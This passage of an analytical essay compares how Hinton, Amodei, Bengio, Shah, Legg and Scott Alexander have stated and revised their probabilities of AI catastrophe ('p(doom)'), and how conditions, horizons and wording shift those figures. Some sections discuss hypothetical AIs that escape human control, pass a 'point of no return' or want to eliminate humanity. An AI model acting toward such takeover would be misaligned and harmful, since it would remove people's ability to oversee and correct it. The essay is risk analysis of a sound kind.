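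Hinton was judging somebody else's number, which is easier than giving his own. People whose best guesses were 5% and 25% might both call 10% not unreasonable. He did say it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese account of the same interview based on Business Insider's report. He also said that he used to think in terms of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or fewer. The account presents these as periods within which the disaster might come, but they closely resemble his estimates for when the technology would arrive, which in March 2023 he had shortened from 20–50 years to 20 or less.

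A month later, Hinton explained what his figures are for. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said that the 10–20% was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hinton told the Guardian he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that people would not get on a bus if told it had a 10% chance of crashing. Either 12% or 18% would serve as such a warning, so a small change in his figure would tell us little about his beliefs.

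In November, Kennedy asked Hinton whether AI might really exterminate mankind, and Hinton saw "a significant chance of that" (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). This sounds more worried than "not inconceivable", his answer to nearly the same question in 2023. But he openly declined to commit himself then, and "significant" could mean anything from a few percent upward.

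### Which statements can be compared

Hinton's figures from December 2024 and October 2026 are the most comparable. Both are estimates of 10–20% for the chance that AI wipes out humanity, over a period of a few decades. His public estimate of extinction risk has therefore stayed roughly constant, though it could have moved a fair amount within so wide a range.

The *Newsnight* answer can also be compared with the one from December 2024, since both concern the death of all humans and the decade from 2026 lies inside the thirty years from 2024. If Hinton had spread his 10–20% evenly over those thirty years, each decade would have carried a risk of about 3% to 7%. Accepting 10% for a single decade therefore looks like a rise, or at least a belief that the danger will come sooner, which fits his shorter timelines. However, he never proposed an even spread, and his endorsement of the 10% as "not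 an unreasonable estimate" was lukewarm. The July 2025 figure of about 20% in 20 years suggests the same shift, but it was Thompson's number.

Hinton's takeover figure of April 2025 cannot be compared directly with his other figures. The extinction figures from before and after it concern a different event, and the METR answer, which may also be about takeover, is worded differently and possibly has a wider meaning. The two METR numbers show how far Hinton adjusts for other people's views, but they don't measure change over time. To find out whether his own view has moved since June 2024, an interviewer would have to ask him again for his estimate before that adjustment.

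## Dario Amodei's steady figure for a changing set of harms

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given much the same figure since 2023, as Hinton has, but he usually described the outcome in his own words. Over that period, he began to include a disastrous job market among the harms he mentioned alongside the number. If the number now covers more harms than it used to, his beliefs may have changed even though he still says 25%.

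| Date and occasion | Outcome | Who worded it | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, Fortune conference | "This will go wrong" | Amodei | "Maybe 10% or 20%" |
| October 2023, podcast with Logan Bartlett | Catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization" | Amodei | 10–25% |
| September 2025, Axios summit | Things go "really, really badly" | Amodei | 25% |
| June 2026, Bloomberg | "Civilizational collapse" | The interviewer | 10–25% |

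### Two ranges in 2023

*A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023) reports that when the journalist Jeremy Kahn asked Amodei about existential risk at the Fortune conference, Amodei divided his worries into short-, medium- and long-term risks. The short-term risks were problems such as bias and misinformation. In the medium term, people could use models that had improved at science and engineering to do "very bad things". In the long term, models that act in the world might become too autonomous to stop or control, with existential risk at the "extreme end". Kahn then asked whether he was an optimist or a pessimist. Amodei guessed that things would go really well, with a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong.

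Amodei did not say which tiers "go wrong" covered. It can't have included the first, since he described bias and misinformation as problems people already faced. None of the tiers included job losses, but Kahn had asked about existential risk, so we can't conclude that Amodei was unconcerned about jobs.

Amodei gave his better-known range in October, in the Logan Bartlett Show episode *Dario Amodei’s (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023). Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023) quotes him giving a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". This range combined the risk of people misusing AI with the risk of the AI itself failing.

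This wording sets a minimum size for the harm, so it covers more than extinction. An engineered pandemic that killed a billion people would presumably count. Amodei didn't give a time frame or say whether the figure assumed that companies would build much more powerful AI.

A civilization-scale catastrophe is a narrower outcome than things going wrong, so it should not be more probable. Yet the top of Amodei's range rose from 20% to 25% in three months. He may have become more worried over the summer, but the two ranges overlap from 10% to 20%, so the same estimate could fit both answers.

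### "Really, really badly"

In September 2025, Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei asked Amodei on stage for his p(doom). According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he replied, "I really hate that term," then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". He had just listed danger from autonomous AI, trade-offs over national security, and a job market that goes very wrong.

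He dislikes the label "doomer" as well as the term. The previous month, Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, had quoted him as saying that he gets very angry when people call him a doomer. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a Bloomberg interview, he complained that people cut his warnings down to three seconds of "doom is coming", which he said was definitely not his message. The question there was about unemployment, so "doom" also covered that. Because he answered VandeHei in his own words, we can't assume that his 25% refers to any standard definition of p(doom).

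His other remarks at the summit limit what the 25% can include. Shibu (2025), in *The CEO of a $183 Billion AI Startup*, reports that he called it "likely" that AI would take over jobs. He was less sure of his more drastic prediction, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Axios' *Washington's next big debate* (2025) quotes his explanation that "when an exponential is moving very quickly, you can't be sure". Since he gave only a 25% chance of things going really badly, that outcome must involve something considerably worse than the job losses he considered likely.

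How much worse is unclear. Amodei has described a possible future with very fast economic growth, high unemployment and high inequality. Few people would say that things had gone "really, really well" in that future, and since his two percentages add up to 100, a strict reading would put it among the bad outcomes. But he was probably giving a rough split to a live audience, and may not have assigned every middling future to one side or the other.

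### From "badly" to the destruction of humanity

Reporters began turning Amodei's figure into a probability of extinction soon after the 2023 podcast. NewsBusters' *Ex-ChatGPT Researcher* (2023) said he warned of a one-in-four chance that AI would wipe out humanity, then quoted his words, including the 10–25% range. The paraphrase drops the lower end of the range and replaces a civilization-scale catastrophe with everyone's death. If half of such catastrophes left survivors, for example, his range would imply a 5% to 12.5% chance of extinction, at most half of what NewsBusters reported.

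In June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* defined p(doom) as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity, and gave Amodei's as 10–25%. It also said that AI's makers put the chance that it "wipes away our species" at one in ten, or perhaps one in five. This definition excludes misuse of weaker systems, though Amodei's 2023 figure included misuse.

Axios' report on the September summit quotes him accurately but explains p(doom) as the probability that things go wrong with AI, "specifically that it destroys humanity". It adds that he had given a p(doom) of 25% in the past, which makes him seem to be repeating himself. His earlier figure was a range of 10% to 25%, and he had moved to the top of it. A reader who took the middle of that range, 17.5%, as his earlier view would see a clear increase.

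Other outlets defined "badly" in their own ways. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* listed scenarios that threaten "societal systems", existential risks, badly misused AI and runaway outcomes, but did not mention jobs. The headline of Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* applied the figure to AI that "could threaten job losses and security risks", while the end of the article calls it a 25% chance of AI "dooming us all". The headline's version is hard to reconcile with Amodei's own remarks, since he thought AI was likely to take over jobs.

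Two Axios articles from September 9, 2026 handled the figure differently. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported a 10–25% chance of "a catastrophic outcome", close to the 2023 wording, and warned that people mean different things by "doom". The other article, about the debate after Coxon's resignation, kept the quotation "really, really badly" but presented it as echoing Hubinger's much narrower claim about extinction within a decade.

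### The figure Bloomberg put to him

In *Inside Anthropic*, a Bloomberg program released in June 2026, Emily Chang told Amodei that he had said there was "roughly a 10 to 25% chance of civilizational collapse". She asked whether something Anthropic built might cause it. He said he certainly hoped not, and attributed "that probability" to the technology itself and to there being many countries and companies, with new companies filling any gap others left. Chang pointed out that nobody would board a plane with a 25% chance of crashing. He agreed that "25% is too high" and said Anthropic was trying to make the probability "much, much lower".

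When Amodei said "25% is too high," he was calling the risk unacceptable. He said nothing to suggest that it was overestimated, though out of context the remark could look like a downward revision. He also did not volunteer a number. The summary published with the transcript of the extended interview describes him as having "reaffirmed" the 10–25% figure, but he only left the interviewer's premise unchallenged.

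Collapse is also a narrower outcome than the one Amodei described in 2023. A stable worldwide dictatorship, for example, could be a civilization-scale catastrophe without any collapse. If "collapse" is taken strictly, the same range for this narrower outcome would suggest that he had become more worried. However, Chang presented the figure as one Amodei had already given, so Amodei probably heard "collapse" as shorthand for his earlier wording.

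### What an unchanged 25% could conceal

Suppose the 2023 figure covered only civilization-scale catastrophes caused by AI failure or misuse, which we can call the original harms. Suppose also that by 2025 Amodei was counting futures that go very badly because of the job market alone. The 2025 figure would then be a sum:

25% = P(original harms) + P(job-market disaster without the original harms)

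If the added harms accounted for 10 percentage points of a 25% figure, the original harms would account for the other 15. Someone who had put the original harms at 25% in 2023 would then have lowered their odds of those harms from 1 to 3 to about 1 to 6, even though their stated figure had stayed the same.

The second term includes only futures in which none of the original harms happens. If mass unemployment led to a breakdown of order in which people used AI-designed weapons against one another, the catastrophe would already have counted as misuse in 2023, so adding job losses to the list would make no difference.

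Because Amodei's 2023 answer was a range, it is also possible that his figure for the original harms was 15% all along and that he moved to 25% because the question had widened. The table shows one example of each case, with numbers chosen only for illustration.

| What happened | Original harms, 2023 | Original harms, 2025 | Jobs alone, 2025 | Total, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The longer list illustrated the same set | 25% | 25% | – | 25% |
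| The set grew and his original worry shrank | 25% | 15% | 10% | 25% |
| The set grew and his original worry stayed the same | 15% | 15% | 10% | 25% |

All three fit both of his answers. The first seems the most natural because his 2023 wording referred to the size of the harm, and a bad enough economic breakdown could have counted under that wording. In his reply to Chang, he also treated the figure as a single continuing estimate, and he gave the technology and the competition to build it as causes, without mentioning jobs. But he was reacting to her wording, so the reply is weak evidence of what he meant at the Axios summit.

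Amodei's quoted answers don't show whether his estimate for the original harms rose, fell or stayed the same. He could settle this by saying that he now includes economic disasters he used to leave out, or that by "really, really badly" he means exactly what he told Bartlett. An interviewer could also ask whether a future with mass unemployment, but no war, pandemic or loss of control, belongs in the 25%, and whether it would have in 2023. Separate probabilities for each kind of harm, like those Christiano published, would be even more useful.

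### Changes without a number

Amodei's other statements in 2026 suggest that his thinking was changing, though not always in the same direction. In the extended Bloomberg interview he warned against complacency because "it's getting to be a bigger and bigger risk", but later said he was "increasingly optimistic" about getting through the dangerous period. He could consistently believe both if he thought people were getting better at handling the danger as it grew, but neither remark shows whether his 25% figure changed.

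His recommendations changed more clearly. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January essay on AI's risks, Amodei favored limited rules while people learned whether the evidence supported stronger ones. He wrote that much more significant action would depend on stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" than there was then. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarized the essay as a warning of "civilization-level damage" without smart and speedy intervention. Because that warning assumes no such intervention, any probability attached to it could be well above his overall figure. By September he was calling AI's exponential growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026).

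A person who goes from asking for limited rules to asking for a slowdown within eight months has probably come to see the danger as greater or closer. But someone whose estimate stayed at 25% might also ask for a slowdown once the critical period seemed near, or once other companies seemed willing to agree to one.

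## Yoshua Bengio and Rohin Shah on whether AGI arrives

Yoshua Bengio was clearer than Amodei about whether his figure assumed that powerful AI would arrive. In July 2023 he told ABC News in Australia that the probability of catastrophe was about 20%, an estimate based partly on a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade. The estimate therefore depended on his timeline as well as on how dangerous he thought such AI would be.

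### How Bengio reached 20%

His other known input was a probability above 50% that AI, or people using it, would turn the technology against humanity at scale. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes his total, "around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic", but leaves out both inputs, so readers there can't tell that the 20% depends on an even chance that human-level AI arrives by 2033.

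If the second input assumes that human-level AI has arrived, multiplying the two gives more than 25%, which is higher than the total he reported. Including the chance that human-level AI arrives after 2033, or that a weaker system causes a catastrophe, would raise the total further, so something else must have lowered his figure.

The most likely explanation is that he also used a third probability, the chance that an attack on humanity at scale would succeed. ABC News presented the two probabilities as only some of those he used. If the chance of an attack is exactly 50%, an 80% chance that it succeeds gives a total of 20% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8). If people have a 50% chance of fending it off, the chance of an attack would have to be 80% to give the same total (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5).

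He may also have been rounding, since "around, like" suggests a rough number. Or he may have lowered his estimate out of respect for less worried colleagues, as Hinton does. That seems less likely, because he said in the same interview that he had been asking people for weeks to convince him not to worry, and that nobody had.

### When only the timeline moves

We can isolate the effect of a changed timeline by setting the danger at exactly 50% and ignoring any third input. The table starts from those numbers and changes one or both.

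| What changes | Human-level AI within a decade | Catastrophe, if it arrives | Catastrophe overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Arrival looks more likely | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| AI looks more dangerous | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Arrival looks more likely and AI less dangerous | 90% | 30% | 27% |

A person who moves from 25% to 45% may have learned nothing new about how AI behaves. Impressive new models could persuade them that human-level AI is close, while their estimate of its danger stays at 50%. Someone who still puts the chance of arrival at 50% but now considers the technology far more dangerous could also reach 45%. In the last row, the person has become much more optimistic about the danger, yet their overall figure has risen slightly.

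Raising the chance of arrival from 50% to 90% multiplies the total by 1.8, whatever the other inputs are, so Bengio's 20% would become 36%. But the chance of arrival can't exceed 100%, so if the danger stays at 50%, the overall figure can't pass 50%. Anyone in this example who reported 60% must have changed their view of the danger as well.

In practice the two beliefs are connected. If human-level AI arrives sooner, researchers and governments have less time to prepare, so a person who shortens their timeline has some reason to raise their estimate of the danger.

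### Bengio's statements after July 2023

Bengio's timeline had shortened before he gave the 20%. In a podcast interview from the fall of 2023, Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, he agreed that he had once expected human-level AI in 20 to 100 years and now expected it in 5 to 20. He dated the change to the previous winter and attributed it to "the reality of GPT". On the old timeline, his probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI within ten years would have been close to zero, however dangerous he thought such AI was.

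He already had some idea of the danger. In 2019 he read *Human Compatible*, a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the difficulty of controlling advanced AI, and began to realize that the problem was not easy. When his timeline changed, he said, it was like "one plus one equals two". So his p(doom) rose mainly because he thought AGI was more likely to arrive, though his estimate of the danger probably rose as well. He had realized more recently that even if researchers found a safe method, somebody could choose to build AI unsafely.

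Two years later, Bengio said that even a 1% chance of extinction, or of a lesser catastrophe such as the destruction of democracy, is "not acceptable" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*). He was describing how much risk he would tolerate, not estimating the risk, so the difference from the 20% in 2023 reflects no change in his estimate of either the chance that AGI arrives or the danger if it does.

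That article's date is also misleading. Fortune ran it on May 12, 2026, but it is a version of a story that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) published the previous October under the same headline, which warns of extinction "within 10 years". A reader who misses the note at the end will mistake old remarks for Bengio's view in May and count the ten years from the wrong date.

In between, Goldman (2026) reported in January, in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, that Bengio's optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. Three years earlier, Bengio had felt "desperate" and had no notion of how to fix the problem. The change came from his work on what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would estimate whether statements are true and have no goals of its own. He was now very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals.

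Bengio had become more optimistic about the danger from powerful AI, but nothing in the interview suggests that he thought such AI had become less likely or more distant. In fact, he said that AI's ability to act on its own had progressed "in an exponential way". The danger may also have fallen less than his optimism implies, because a safe method helps only if companies adopt it in time, and Goldman notes that most leading labs were heading in a very different direction. Bengio hoped the method would be ready before other systems became powerful enough to cause terrible problems, so his optimism partly depended on how soon he expected such systems to arrive.

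In April 2026 Rob Wiblin, a host at the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, asked Bengio whether his 20% estimate had gone up or down. Bengio said he preferred to "stay out of the p(doom) game", because giving a number would be a big commitment about what was going to happen and there are no scientific data from which to calculate one. He said the probability could be small or large, but much of that range was too high for his taste. In 2023, only months after giving the 20%, he had told Obsolete that it was hard to be quantitative about such risks, so his refusal in 2026 isn't evidence that his estimate had changed.

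He gave other numbers in the same conversation, but none of them is a p(doom). He repeated that a 1% chance of disaster was unacceptable. He said politicians should be alarmed by even a 10% chance that AI becomes capable enough to rival humans in the coming years, a hypothetical figure for whether such AI arrives. He also wanted something like 99.999% assurance as AI approaches superintelligence, then specified that he meant only assurance about deceptive behavior by the AI.

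He did reveal a change in the kind of catastrophe he expected. According to Wiblin's summary, Bengio now worried that misuse and concentration of power might be even more likely than accidental loss of control, partly because he now saw a way to avoid losing control. In particular, he feared that a small group would use AI to build a worldwide dictatorship. Dictatorship could therefore have become the more likely outcome even if its own probability had not risen.

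Suppose Bengio had once put loss of control at 30% and dictatorship at 20%, both on the assumption that human-level AI arrives. If loss of control then fell to 10% and dictatorship stayed at 20%, dictatorship would become the greater risk. The total would fall from 50% to 30%, ignoring futures that contain both. Multiplying that 30% by a 90% chance of arrival gives the 27% in the last row of the table. These numbers are invented, but they show how Bengio could have become much more hopeful about AI's behavior and still have had no reason to lower his 20%.

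By November Bengio sounded more pessimistic again. CBS News quoted him in the headline *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. He could have meant that powerful AI is approaching quickly, or that companies are taking risks as they compete to build it, so we can't tell from the remark which of these beliefs had changed, if either had. He may also still have had hopes for Scientist AI, since a person can think that a solution exists and that the industry is ignoring it in its hurry.

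### Shah's 10% and 5%

The AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah attached a different condition to his best-known figure. In a 2019 interview he put the risk from AI at about 10% if longtermists took no action. Longtermists give great moral weight to humanity's distant future, and many work on preventing existential catastrophe. People cited the interview as an example of optimism among AI researchers.

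In online discussion of the interview after Ord published *The Precipice* in 2020, Shah compared his estimate with Ord's, which was 20% if AGI arrives this century. Ord's figure allowed for efforts to reduce the risk, so Shah adjusted his own 10% to do the same. He supposed that action by longtermists could halve the risk, which gave 5%, and he called this figure unconditional because he expected that action to happen. Ord's figure was four times as high, a difference Shah thought was "really not very much" given how uncertain both numbers were.

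| Whose estimate | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Shah | No action by longtermists | 10% |
| Shah | None; includes the action he expects | 5% |
| Shah, revised | No action by longtermists | About 15% |
| Shah, revised | None; includes the action he expects | About 9% |
| Ord | AGI arrives this century | 20% |
| Ord | None; covers the next hundred years | 10% |

The table lists 10% for both Shah and Ord, but they agree less than that suggests. Ord's 10% accounts for the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive in the period and for the efforts he expects people to make. Dividing it by his 20% gives a roughly 50% chance of AGI, the same as Bengio's, but over a century instead of a decade. Shah's 10% leaves out the efforts of longtermists and has no stated deadline.

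Assuming that AGI arrives this century doubles Ord's figure but hardly changes Shah's. Shah said that his 5% would become only "very slightly higher", because people would have less time to prepare. The increase is probably so small because his 5% covers AGI whenever it comes, even in 2150. If his figure had covered only the period up to 2100, and he had given AGI a 50% chance of arriving by then, assuming its arrival would have doubled his figure too.

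A reader asked whether Shah's 5% estimate included misuse of AI, or indirect dangers such as AI forcing leaders to make nuclear decisions faster. Shah replied that it covered only misalignment. Bengio's 20% included people turning AI against humanity, so the two figures don't show that Bengio thought misaligned AI was four times as dangerous as Shah did.

Shah also guessed that if longtermists did far more than he expected, the risk might fall to 1 in 25 or 1 in 30, or to 1 in 1,000 if their work was very successful. He called the 1 in 20 "very made up", even more so than the 1 in 10 on which all these numbers depended.

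During the discussion he did change his mind, after realizing that he was quite pessimistic about futures in which AI's abilities jump suddenly instead of growing gradually. He thought this should add about 5 percentage points to his figure without longtermist action and about 4 to his figure with it, giving the revised estimates in the table. By his numbers, longtermist action removes half of the original 10 points but only one of the 5 new ones, which suggests that he expected preparation to help much less if progress was sudden.

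A chronological list of Shah's figures might read 10%, 5% and 9%, but only the rise reflects a change in his beliefs. The fall from 10% to 5% came entirely from dropping the condition that longtermists do nothing. When he moved from 5% to 9%, the question stayed the same and he gave a reason for revising his estimate.

The person who raised these questions joked that people might have to stop calling Shah an optimist. Shah thought the label came from people whose estimates were much higher than his. He guessed that the median at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, was around 50%. He thought even 5% would have put him on the pessimistic side at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

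### Shane Legg's answer from 2011

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a figure conditional on the arrival of human-level AI. In 2011, a LessWrong interviewer asked him for the probability of human extinction as a result of "badly done AI". Legg replied that it depended on definitions, since extinction within a year of human-level AI was very different from extinction within a million years. For extinction within a year, he said, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

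His answer depended heavily on the time horizon. He thought humans would probably die out eventually and that technology would likely play a part, so his probability of extinction from any cause over a million years was above 50%. His answer for the single year after human-level AI could have been as low as 5%.

Legg gave his timeline in the same interview. TIME reports that he put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%, a prediction he said he had first made years earlier. Multiplying that by his 5% to 50% gives a 2.5% to 25% chance of extinction by about 2029. That range is probably too high, because he assumed no wars or disasters in his timeline and his 5% to 50% was conditional on developers building the AI badly.

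A widely consulted online table of p(doom) values lists Legg at about 5–50% and dates the entry May 23, 2025, but omits the one-year limit and the assumption that human-level AI exists. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the correct year and includes both conditions. Legg may well have held the same view in 2025, since a probability that assumes human-level AI need not change as the technology gets closer. But a reader who relies on the table will mistake a 14-year-old answer for a recent one, and might compare it with a new statement from Legg as if only a year or so had passed.

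## Scott Alexander's 20% with and without a pause

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, put his p(doom) at around 33% in 2023 and at 20% in 2025. In June 2026 he gave a 40% chance that the United States and China would agree to pause AI development. He calculated that this might lower his p(doom) to 12%, but he kept it at 20% and explained why.

### The 33% of March 2023

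In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Alexander listed other people's estimates, which ranged from 2% to more than 90%, and gave his own as "probably around 33%". He thought survival was more likely, at least in the short run, but called it "very plausible that we die".

The event is therefore human extinction, or close to it. The essay now opens with a debate over "the risk of human extinction", but the copy the SSC Podcast (2023) posted twelve days after publication has only "the risk", so Alexander probably added the other words later. This makes little difference because "we die" refers to the same event. But some of the 33% may cover disempowerment, because his case for pessimism ends with AIs that might surpass us "until we stop being relevant".

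Alexander set no deadline for his 33% estimate. For readers who wanted dates, he suggested AI as capable as human geniuses in the 2030s and AI able to kill everyone in the 2040s. He thought humanity might survive if, among other possibilities, people saw AIs fail, became frightened and agreed to slow progress. He didn't say how likely that was, but the 33% already included some chance of it.

### When the 20% appeared

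Alexander's earliest clear statement of the 20% came in April 2025, on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, were there to discuss *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that they had produced with several other forecasters. Kokotajlo gave a p(doom) of 70%. Alexander said he was "more like 20%", the lowest on the team. He didn't present the number as new, so he may have settled on it earlier.

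Part of the gap between the two men's figures comes from which outcomes they count as doom. Kokotajlo explained his 70% by listing what had to go right, including a power-sharing deal to prevent a dictatorship or oligarchy. Alexander said his own figure was "literally just p(doom) and not p(doom or oligarchy)", and that the 80% of futures in which we survive contained many very bad things. A later summary of podcast interviews, *P(doom) ranges from 10% to 99% depending on who you ask*, puts both men at around 20%, so it shows no disagreement between them.

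Alexander also gave a 20% chance in the interview that events would move as fast as they do in *AI 2027*. That is a forecast about speed, so it doesn't belong among his p(doom) figures.

Scott Alexander was not considering a pause when he gave the 20% figure. He wrote in 2026 that it dated from before he thought pausing was a realistic option, and his April 2025 Astral Codex Ten post, *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, supports this. If AI progressed as quickly as AI 2027 describes, he expected no time even for safety legislation. He also thought AI's skill at hacking would weaken the case for a pause, because Americans would not want to fall behind China's automated hackers.

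### From 20% to 44%

Alexander wrote *My AI Opinions* for Astral Codex Ten in June 2026 after someone misinterpreted his views. In it, he ties the 20% to a much more exact event than before. He defines a "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. The AI might be able to kill everyone at once, or it might control so much of the government and economy that people could no longer coordinate to change course. It must also be able to survive without humans, which includes keeping the power on.

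Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass this point will want to eliminate the human population. This assumes that companies keep working on safety about as hard as they do now. If they did only what ordinary commercial incentives encourage, he would say 50%.

He then adds a 30% chance that, if those AIs do not eliminate us, human potential is permanently curtailed in some other way. The AIs might be partly misaligned, or they might serve a regime with abhorrent values. A nuclear war or a bioweapon that kills everyone might also intervene on the way to superintelligence. The 30% applies only to the 80% of cases that remain, so the chance of either outcome is:

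0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.20 + 0.24 = 0.44

This assumes that an AI that wants to eliminate humanity will do so, which follows almost directly from the definition of the point of no return. It also assumes that some AI eventually reaches that point.

Alexander's figure for existential catastrophe is therefore 44%, more than twice the number usually quoted for him. His figure for extinction is between 20% and 44%, because the additional 24 points include the bioweapon. The 44% is also not quite the "doom or oligarchy" figure he declined to give in 2025, because it leaves out many oligarchies. He now thinks most successful coups would probably turn out fine, since a dictator in a world of plenty would have little reason to be brutal.

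His other forecasts are consistent with it. He gives a 40% chance that people living in 2100 will see their world as a utopia, which fits within the 56% chance that nothing has permanently curtailed human potential.

### Why the 20% did not become 12%

The pause Alexander has in mind is mostly a slowdown. The United States and China would monitor each other's data centers and slow training enough for researchers to test each generation of AI thoroughly. He thinks a good agreement could gain 20 to 50 years, and sees a 40% chance of one before the point of no return.

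To see how that affects his p(doom), we can separate futures with a pause from those without:

P(doom) = P(no pause) × P(doom | no pause) + P(pause) × P(doom | pause)

If the risk is 20% without a pause and zero with one, the overall risk is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0, or 12%. Alexander considers and rejects this figure. It is right only if a pause removes the danger completely and the futures with a pause would otherwise have been as dangerous as the rest.

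He doubts that they would have been. Longer timelines and more warning shots make a pause more likely, he argues, and they also make it more likely that alignment succeeds. ("Warning shot" is his term for an AI disaster, or near-disaster, that frightens people as much as the September 11 attacks did.) Suppose that half of all possible futures are fairly safe and half are more dangerous, with these invented numbers:

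| | Safer futures | More dangerous futures |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of doom if there is no pause | 5% | 35% |
| Chance of a pause | 60% | 20% |

The averages match Alexander's 20% for doom and 40% for a pause, but most of the pauses now happen where the danger is lowest. Even if every pause removed all the danger, the overall probability of doom would fall only to 15% (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.35).

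The argument is sound, but it keeps the figure at 20% only if every pause happens in a future that would have turned out well anyway. It may also be weaker than Alexander suggests. A disaster caused by AI makes a pause more likely, but it also shows that AIs in that world are prone to do terrible things, so some pauses would come in the more dangerous futures.

His next argument is that a pause mostly postpones the moment of reckoning, and that "p(doom) calculations don't give points for delay". Whether they do depends on the horizon. In the scenario Alexander considers most likely, the point of no return comes around 2040. Suppose a 30-year pause would move it to 2070 and leave the danger at 20%:

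| Question | With no chance of a pause | With a 40% chance of a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Doom by 2050 | 20% | 12% |
| Doom by 2100 | 20% | 20% |
| Doom at any time | 20% | 20% |

The correct answer for the period to 2050 is 12%, because a pause keeps the critical moment outside that period. A delay lowers the figure unless the period is long enough to include the postponed danger or has no end date. Alexander's figure has no end date, since it concerns the first AIs past the point of no return, whenever that comes. His argument is therefore valid for his own figure but not for a forecast with a deadline.

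Even if Alexander's p(doom) from AI has no time limit, a long pause would lower it because humanity might destroy itself in some other way first. He guesses that over a 30-year pause, the chance of this would be 5% from bioweapons, 5% from nuclear weapons and 5% from social decline. If these add up to 15%, AI could kill us only in the remaining 85% of futures. Since 20% of 85% is 17%, the p(doom) from AI would fall by three percentage points. Alexander still favors a pause, partly because it might be much shorter than 30 years.

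The weakest part of his reasoning is his estimate of how much a pause would help researchers. When he explains why he keeps the 20%, he says a pause might help alignment "a little". Elsewhere in the essay, he puts a difference of 20 percentage points in p(doom) between an excellent alignment team with plenty of computing power and years to work, and a mediocre team rushed by its company. A pause would give researchers those years, though it wouldn't make a mediocre team excellent. If it achieved only a quarter of that difference, the danger after a pause would be 15% instead of 20%, and the overall figure would be 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 18%.

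Other people expect a pause to make a much bigger difference. Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, has a p(doom) of 40%, and PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* notes that most of the remaining 60% consists of "we can pause". If pausing accounts for 50 of those 60 points, futures without a pause make up the other 50%. His p(doom) without a pause is then 0.40 divided by 0.50, or 80%, which is double his overall figure.

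### Rounding and attachment

Alexander thinks his real p(doom) is a few points above 20% if there is no pause, and a few points below 20% if there may or may not be one. He rounds both to 20% because people get annoyed at "excessively specific probabilities like 18%".

The rounding hides more than a few points. If his figure is 23% without a pause and 18% overall, the formula above gives his figure for futures with a pause:

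(0.18 − 0.60 × 0.23) ÷ 0.40 = 0.105

He would then think doom less than half as likely in futures with a pause as in futures without one, partly because the pause helps and partly because the futures that get a pause were safer to begin with. He has come to support campaigning for a pause, though nervously, because he worries that a badly designed one could make things worse. Readers who see 20% in both places would wrongly conclude that he thinks a pause is useless.

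Rounding to the nearest ten also hides some changes in belief and exaggerates others. Any estimate from 15% to just under 25% rounds to 20%, so Alexander's estimate could move by almost ten points without changing the figure he gives. But a move from 24% to 26% would change that figure from 20% to 30% and look like a major change of mind.

Alexander admits that he may also have stayed at 20% because he is too attached to a number with "socially useful properties", such as not sounding too high or too low. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has joked about the same temptation. In *On being wrong about AI*, he says he got his p(doom) of 2% by taking the geometric mean of what his rationalist friends would consider sane, about 50%, and what his other friends would, about 0.1% (the square root of 0.5 × 0.001 is about 0.022). This ensured that both groups would "sneer at me equally".

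Alexander argues seriously for his 20%. But if he likes the number partly for how it sounds, his repeating it is weak evidence that his beliefs have stayed the same. Between April 2025 and June 2026, he went from seeing little prospect of a pause to giving one a 40% chance, yet his p(doom) stayed at 20%. One reader of *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* suggests asking people about policies instead, which would have revealed Alexander's change immediately.

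### Whether the fall from 33% was a change of belief

| | March 2023 | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | "We die" | Humanity does not survive | The first AIs past the point of no return want to eliminate us |
| Horizon | None | None | None |
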